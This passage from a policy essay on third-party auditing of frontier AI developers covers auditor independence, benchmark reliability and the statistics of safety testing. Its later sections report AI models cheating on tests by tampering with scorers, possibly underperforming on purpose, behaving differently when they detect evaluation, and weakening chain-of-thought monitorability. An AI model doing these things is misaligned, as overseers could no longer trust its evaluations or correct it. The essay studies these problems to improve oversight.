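Rules on dismissal determine whether an auditor can deliver bad news without being removed. Andersen kept the Enron account but removed the expert who had annoyed the client, so a good rule would cover individual staff as well as firms. Last, a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited makes it harder for them to use the audit to get a job there. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, since someone who has just left a developer may find it hard to criticise former colleagues' work.

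The table scores each scheme by whether it has these safeguards. The column for the FRONTIER Act covers IVOs, not the yearly compliance auditors.

| Safeguard | White House accord | Illinois's SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Compulsory government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company selects the auditor | No | No | Partly. The company chooses, but only from licensed firms. | Yes |
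| Someone other than the company pays | No | No | No | Yes, if Congress funds the agency |
| Someone re-checks the work | No | No routine re-check, though the state receives the report | Partly. The government can order extra assessments and revoke licences. | Partly. Congress can have the agency's work reviewed. |
| The company can't dismiss a critical auditor | No | No known protection | No known protection, but each report reaches the government at the same time as the company | Yes, though the president can dismiss most officials |
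| Staff must wait before changing sides | Not in the published terms | No known waiting period | No known waiting period, though IVOs must show independence from the industry | Partly. Federal ethics rules limit work on a former employer's affairs and later lobbying. |

Government testing is the most independent option, mostly because the tester has no client. The FRONTIER Act goes further than the other private schemes, but, as in Gujarat's old system, the company would still choose its own licensed auditor. A small amendment could instead have the Commerce Department official who licenses IVOs assign one to each developer, set the fee and pay another IVO to repeat a sample of the tests. Private auditors would still do the work, and developers would still pay for it.

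The accord's signatories could do something similar without waiting for Congress. Each could let its independent board committee hire the auditor for a fixed term of several years and publish the reasons if it ended the contract early.

### The case for letting companies pay

The best argument for the present arrangement is that auditors need a reputation for honesty to keep getting work. An auditor's approval is worth buying only while people believe it. If the public learned that METR had softened a finding to please Anthropic, METR's approval would lose value to every other developer too.

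There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found that a few auditors in the old, corrupt market did good work and seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. But the economists suspect that these auditors used their reputations to protect selected clients from the regulator, and plants with better auditors did receive fewer costly penalties. If so, an auditor can build a reputation through honest work and then use it to protect the clients that pay the most.

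Andersen's collapse can also support either side. Clients left quickly once the scandal broke, so a bad reputation clearly hurt the firm, but the risk of losing them had not stopped it from approving Enron's accounts. Concern for reputation best keeps auditors careful when errors come to light soon and people can tell who was at fault. An AI auditor might wrongly call a risk low for years before anything happened, and even if it had been careless, a catastrophe might never happen to reveal the error.

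Product safety testing is a more encouraging example, with a good record even though manufacturers choose and pay UL and its competitors to test their electrical equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises the laboratories that may certify equipment for American workplaces, requires them to be independent of manufacturers and audits them itself. The laboratories apply detailed written standards, and a rival can repeat a test on the same kind of lamp. This makes a lenient laboratory easier to catch. Company fees may therefore do little harm when the test is well defined and somebody supervises the testers, but AI audits do not yet have well-defined tests or a supervisor. The claim that a filter blocks a fixed list of questions about nerve agents could be tested much as a lamp is, but a claim of "very low alignment risk" could not.

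Making the auditor a public official does not guarantee independence. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that new political leaders can weaken a watchdog without abolishing it. A captured regulator may do more damage than a captured private auditor, because companies can't go elsewhere and the public is more likely to trust an official finding. This is a good reason to have both a private auditor and a public body that rechecks its work, since a company would have to influence both to hide a problem.

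### Too few clients and too few auditors

A large financial audit firm can survive losing almost any one client because it has thousands of possible clients, but AI auditors have perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues note that independence becomes a concern in other fields when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six of the accord's signatories, and had no other business, would get about 17% from each. If it had only two of them as clients, it would get half its income from each. Accounting firms with many other clients could easily stay below those thresholds, but the specialists who know most about AI models could not.

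Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI safety. Many of the other experts have worked for a developer and own shares in it, which they may struggle to sell quickly while the company is private. A strict ban on shareholders and a long waiting period would protect independence, but might leave too few people who understand the systems.

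As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose applying the strictest rules to whoever leads an audit. The leader could not own shares in the developer, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could advise on a narrow technical question but not run the audit. This seems sensible for now, provided the leader knows enough to disagree with the adviser.

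Random assignment would still work with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. But if an official assigned AI auditors by lot, a lenient auditor could not win more work even if only four were qualified. Each assignment should probably last several years, because learning how a frontier developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason. Re-checks would be harder to arrange with so few auditors, since the re-checker might have worked with the auditor before or hope to later. Government testers such as CAISI could do some of the re-checks.

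Evaluators would still depend on developers for access, however, even if someone else paid them. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's models, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access, as an accountant might to keep a fee. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce that pressure if the company could not replace the auditor.

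## Whether outsiders can measure what companies claim

Even an auditor that the company can't choose or dismiss needs a way to check the company's claims. Accountants check revenue by tracing a sample of sales to contracts and bank records, and two competent firms should arrive at nearly the same figure. With AI, how well outsiders can check a claim depends heavily on what it is. Outsiders with good access can already check most test scores and most statements about what a company did, but they can't yet confirm that a severe risk is very low, and more access would only partly help. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal evidence this autumn, but wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it too.

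### Why a second tester gets a different score

The model may have been trained on the test, because the questions and answers can get into its training data by accident. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this with the Remote Labor Index. They kept most of the projects private and made sure that nobody could find the descriptions through a web search. They also block websites that show parts of the finished work.

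However, private questions are no longer private once somebody runs them on a company's servers. An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the questions. Without that access, the auditor would have to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model's score fell. This is slow, and the company could reply that the new questions were harder.

A model's score also depends on the tools, computing budget and scaffold it is given. The scaffold is the program that passes the model its task and carries out its commands. The Remote Labor Index doesn't prescribe one. METR picks one for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks and fixing whatever causes spurious failures, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs the model six times on every task in a larger set and checks that the model had a big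 enough budget. The process takes at least a week or two and involves many judgement calls. A company that has worked with its model for months will often find a better scaffold than an outsider can in two weeks, so a lower outside score doesn't show that the company exaggerated.

Companies sometimes test a different model from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but readers could easily have missed it.

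The same launch also illustrates selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, counted 27 private versions that Meta had tried on the site beforehand. Picking the best of several results raises a score even if every result is honest. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the model's true average, and nobody who sees only that run can tell that the score is inflated.

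Models also cheat on tests, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the program that scores their work. METR uses AI and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then review each one.

An auditor could deal with most of these problems if the company handed over the exact model, the scaffold, the budget, the raw outputs and a list of every run. Readers of a system card seldom get that much. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes precise test conditions or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. New criteria and new companies in the sample may explain part of the fall. The index measures only how much companies disclose,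 so a developer could score well with a long and inaccurate report.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these to catch afterwards, because a company can leave a run off the list. American law provides a partial remedy in medicine by making drug companies register most clinical trials in a public database, partly so that they can't hide the disappointing ones. AI developers could likewise tell an auditor which tests they plan to run, and with what settings, before running them.

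### How precise is 41.3%?

Even a perfectly run test has a margin of error. For a score p on n projects, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the 230 private projects of the Remote Labor Index, so the standard error is √(0.413 × 0.587 / 230), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 6.4 points either way, so the model's true rate on projects of this kind is probably between 35% and 48%. With all 240 projects, the margin would be 6.2 points.

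This margin reflects chance in which projects the benchmark contains, so it matters for predicting how Fable 5.2 would do on other freelance jobs. It cannot explain a six-point gap between two gradings of the same finished work, because both graders would be looking at the same projects. An auditor who regraded all 230 projects and got 35% would have found a real disagreement about how the work was graded.

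It is unclear how often graders would disagree. Mazeika and colleagues reported that their graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent at publication completed only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time by chance. If the 94% comes mainly from those early agents, it is weak evidence of how often graders would agree about a model that passes two times in five, and an auditor would want a new figure.

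The margin is also valid only if the projects are a random sample of the work people care about. The benchmark covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It excludes work that involves dealing with other people or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Its creators consider the remaining work highly representative of remote work, and it is closer than most benchmarks. But an auditor should still object if a company with an accurate score of 41% claimed that its model could do 41% of remote jobs.

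### METR's 27 hours

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known outside measurement of what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model takes, which is usually much less.

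*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, finds that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

METR needed harder tasks because the models had become too capable for the old ones. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. By March, the set was nearly useless for measuring the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Anthropic had claimed 8 hours or 50, an auditor could not have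 used this test to disprove either figure. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The new tasks may also soon become too easy. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, the best public models will reach about 270 hours by late 2027. Testers will then need tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks. Having three people attempt each of 30 such tasks would take more than 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work.

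Outsiders can check some of METR's analysis because METR publishes its code and much of its data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objected that METR treats the human times as exact when some are based on a few attempts or an educated guess. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62.

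Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An auditor could support a claim that horizons are growing fast, but should be wary of a claim that a model is "twice as capable" because its horizon has doubled.

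All of these numbers are for tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. But Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

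That is a serious gap for claims about AI taking over AI research, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

AI models also seem to do much worse on ordinary work inside companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks are of different kinds and the benchmark horizons are extrapolated. Still, a customer who used a company's accurate benchmark result to predict performance in their own office could be badly disappointed.

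### Three hundred thousand clean trials

Testers can usually check a capability claim by watching the model succeed at a task, but safety claims tend to be that a model will almost never do something, which takes far more evidence to show.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. A tester runs n conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

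A test of 100 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 such trials show that it is below 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one fails. The developer's claim of 1 in 100,000 is not especially ambitious, since a service handling ten million conversations a day would still have 100 failures a day at that rate.

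A tester could afford to ask 300,000 short questions, but 300,000 long tasks for AI agents would cost $15 million at $50 each, the standard budget for a Remote Labor Index project. Someone also has to decide whether each trial was free of failures. If an AI does the grading and misses half of the failures, the tester needs 600,000 trials instead of 300,000.

METR has a related problem measuring high reliability. It doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, because it would need many more tasks and the result would be very sensitive to faulty ones. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect model will score only 99%.

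The formula also overstates how much the trials show, because real trials aren't independent. Running the same scenario again adds less information than running a new one. METR saw this with an agent based on GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

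Safety failures probably cluster in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models would attack strangers' software by running 100 scenarios five times each. If the runs were independent, 500 runs without a failure would imply a failure rate below 0.6%. If all five runs of a scenario always came out the same, the test would in effect have only 100 trials, and the limit would be 3%. The limit may be higher still, since an AI model wrote the scenarios and they may resemble one another.

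Test conversations aren't typical of real use. A failure rate describes a particular mix of conversations, and nobody knows in advance what the mix will be once a model is in use. Attackers make this problem much worse. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Once somebody posts that phrasing online, it may work nearly every time for everyone who copies it.

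Testers can look for such phrasings themselves, and a skilled team will find far more weaknesses this way than by sampling at random. Finding none is useful information, but testers can't convert it into a failure rate.

Actual use is the best source of realistic trials. People have more conversations with a popular model in a day than any tester could run, and an auditor could examine a random sample of the records, with protections for users' privacy. That should work well for common problems such as false medical information. But it can't be done before a model is released, and it can't put a useful limit on the chance of a catastrophe, because even one would be too many.

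### When a model suspects a test

No number of trials will help if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The 300,000 clean results would then put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in real use. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

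An auditor who knows that a model suspects it is being tested still doesn't know in which direction to correct the results. The model may look safer than it is if it behaves well only because of that suspicion, or if it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills so that its developer considers it safe to release. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave its doubts about whether a target was real as a reason to attack it, so the British results may make it look worse than it is.

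One way to investigate is to read the model's chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many instances of cheating. This method works only as long as models write down what they are thinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the UK institute's tests, that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

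METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A developer's answers can cover things that no outside test would reveal, such as whether its training taught the model to hide its reasoning. But METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust. A legal right to see records and question staff would improve the measurement itself, because an auditor could check the answers against the training records.

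Researchers can also look inside the model. In its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When it suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This is promising, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in real use, because nobody knows whether suppressing those patterns fully removed the model's recognition of tests or also affected something else. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

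### Would audits give false comfort?

One could conclude from this that auditing is premature and may do harm. If nobody can measure whether a model's alignment risk is very low, an auditor's signed statement that it is adds no information. Customers might still trust the model more, and legislators might think that somebody had dealt with the problem. Cotra objects to the word "auditing" on similar grounds, because companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm. Supporters of audits concede part of this argument, since Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest assurance levels out of reach for now.

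This is a good argument against giving an opinion on the overall risk, but a much weaker one against auditing, because most of what companies write about safety is more specific. They write that they ran a test, that a filter covers a product, or that a staff survey had a certain result. METR has already corrected statements of this kind, mostly by comparing what Anthropic published with its internal records. That takes expertise, but it doesn't require solving the problem of models that recognise tests.

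Refuting a safety claim is also much easier than confirming one. Even 300,000 trials without a failure would barely support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but three failures in the first 1,000 trials would refute it. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a developer's description of a model is wrong, even if the auditor can never show that the model is safe. Another benefit is that developers who expected such checks would probably make more modest claims.

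Accountants who can't get enough evidence to give an opinion issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which investors treat as a bad sign. An AI auditor could do the same for individual claims, writing that the company had run the tests it described but that no available method could establish whether the risk was very low. The company might then mention only the first half in its press release. It would help to require anyone who advertises an audit to quote the disclaimer as prominently as the rest of the findings.

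Determining which claims an auditor could check today therefore requires going through them one at a time. Anthropic's launch page *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) contains claims that range from easy to nearly impossible to check. For instance, Anthropic states that the new models produce output up to 30% faster than their predecessors, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". The table adds other kinds of claims, including two hypothetical ones about filters and failure rates.

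| Claim | Can an auditor check it now? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Output is up to 30% faster than the previous model's | Yes | Time both models on the same requests |
| The model formalised a famous proof in 30 hours | Yes, with the logs | Run the proof through a proof checker, then look in the logs for the time taken and any human help |
| The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Yes, with access to the outputs and a list of all runs | Confirm the version and settings, and regrade the work |
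| The company ran every test that its safety framework requires | Yes | Compare test records and approvals with the framework and the release date |
| A filter blocks 99% of a fixed list of dangerous questions | Yes, for that list | Run the list on the version that customers get |
| The model completed software migrations that were otherwise infeasible | Partly | Confirm that the migrations happened and ask the engineers what they had tried before |
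| The model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations | Partly | Sample real conversations and search for failures, which can refute the claim more easily than confirm it |
| The model poses very low alignment risk | No | Check the facts behind the judgement, and whether the company's private assessment was less confident |

In most of these rows, the auditor's access matters as much as the method. An auditor with only the public model and the system card could check the speed claim and perhaps the filter, but would have to rely on the company's own account for most of the other claims.

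People worried about catastrophe care most about the last row. An auditor can still check some of the premises behind a developer's case for low risk. If the case depends on a model being no more capable than an earlier one, the auditor can test that. If it depends on monitoring, the auditor can find out whether the monitoring was switched on. An audit should catch false premises, but even if the premises are true, the case may still be wrong because the model may be able to do something that nobody thought to test.
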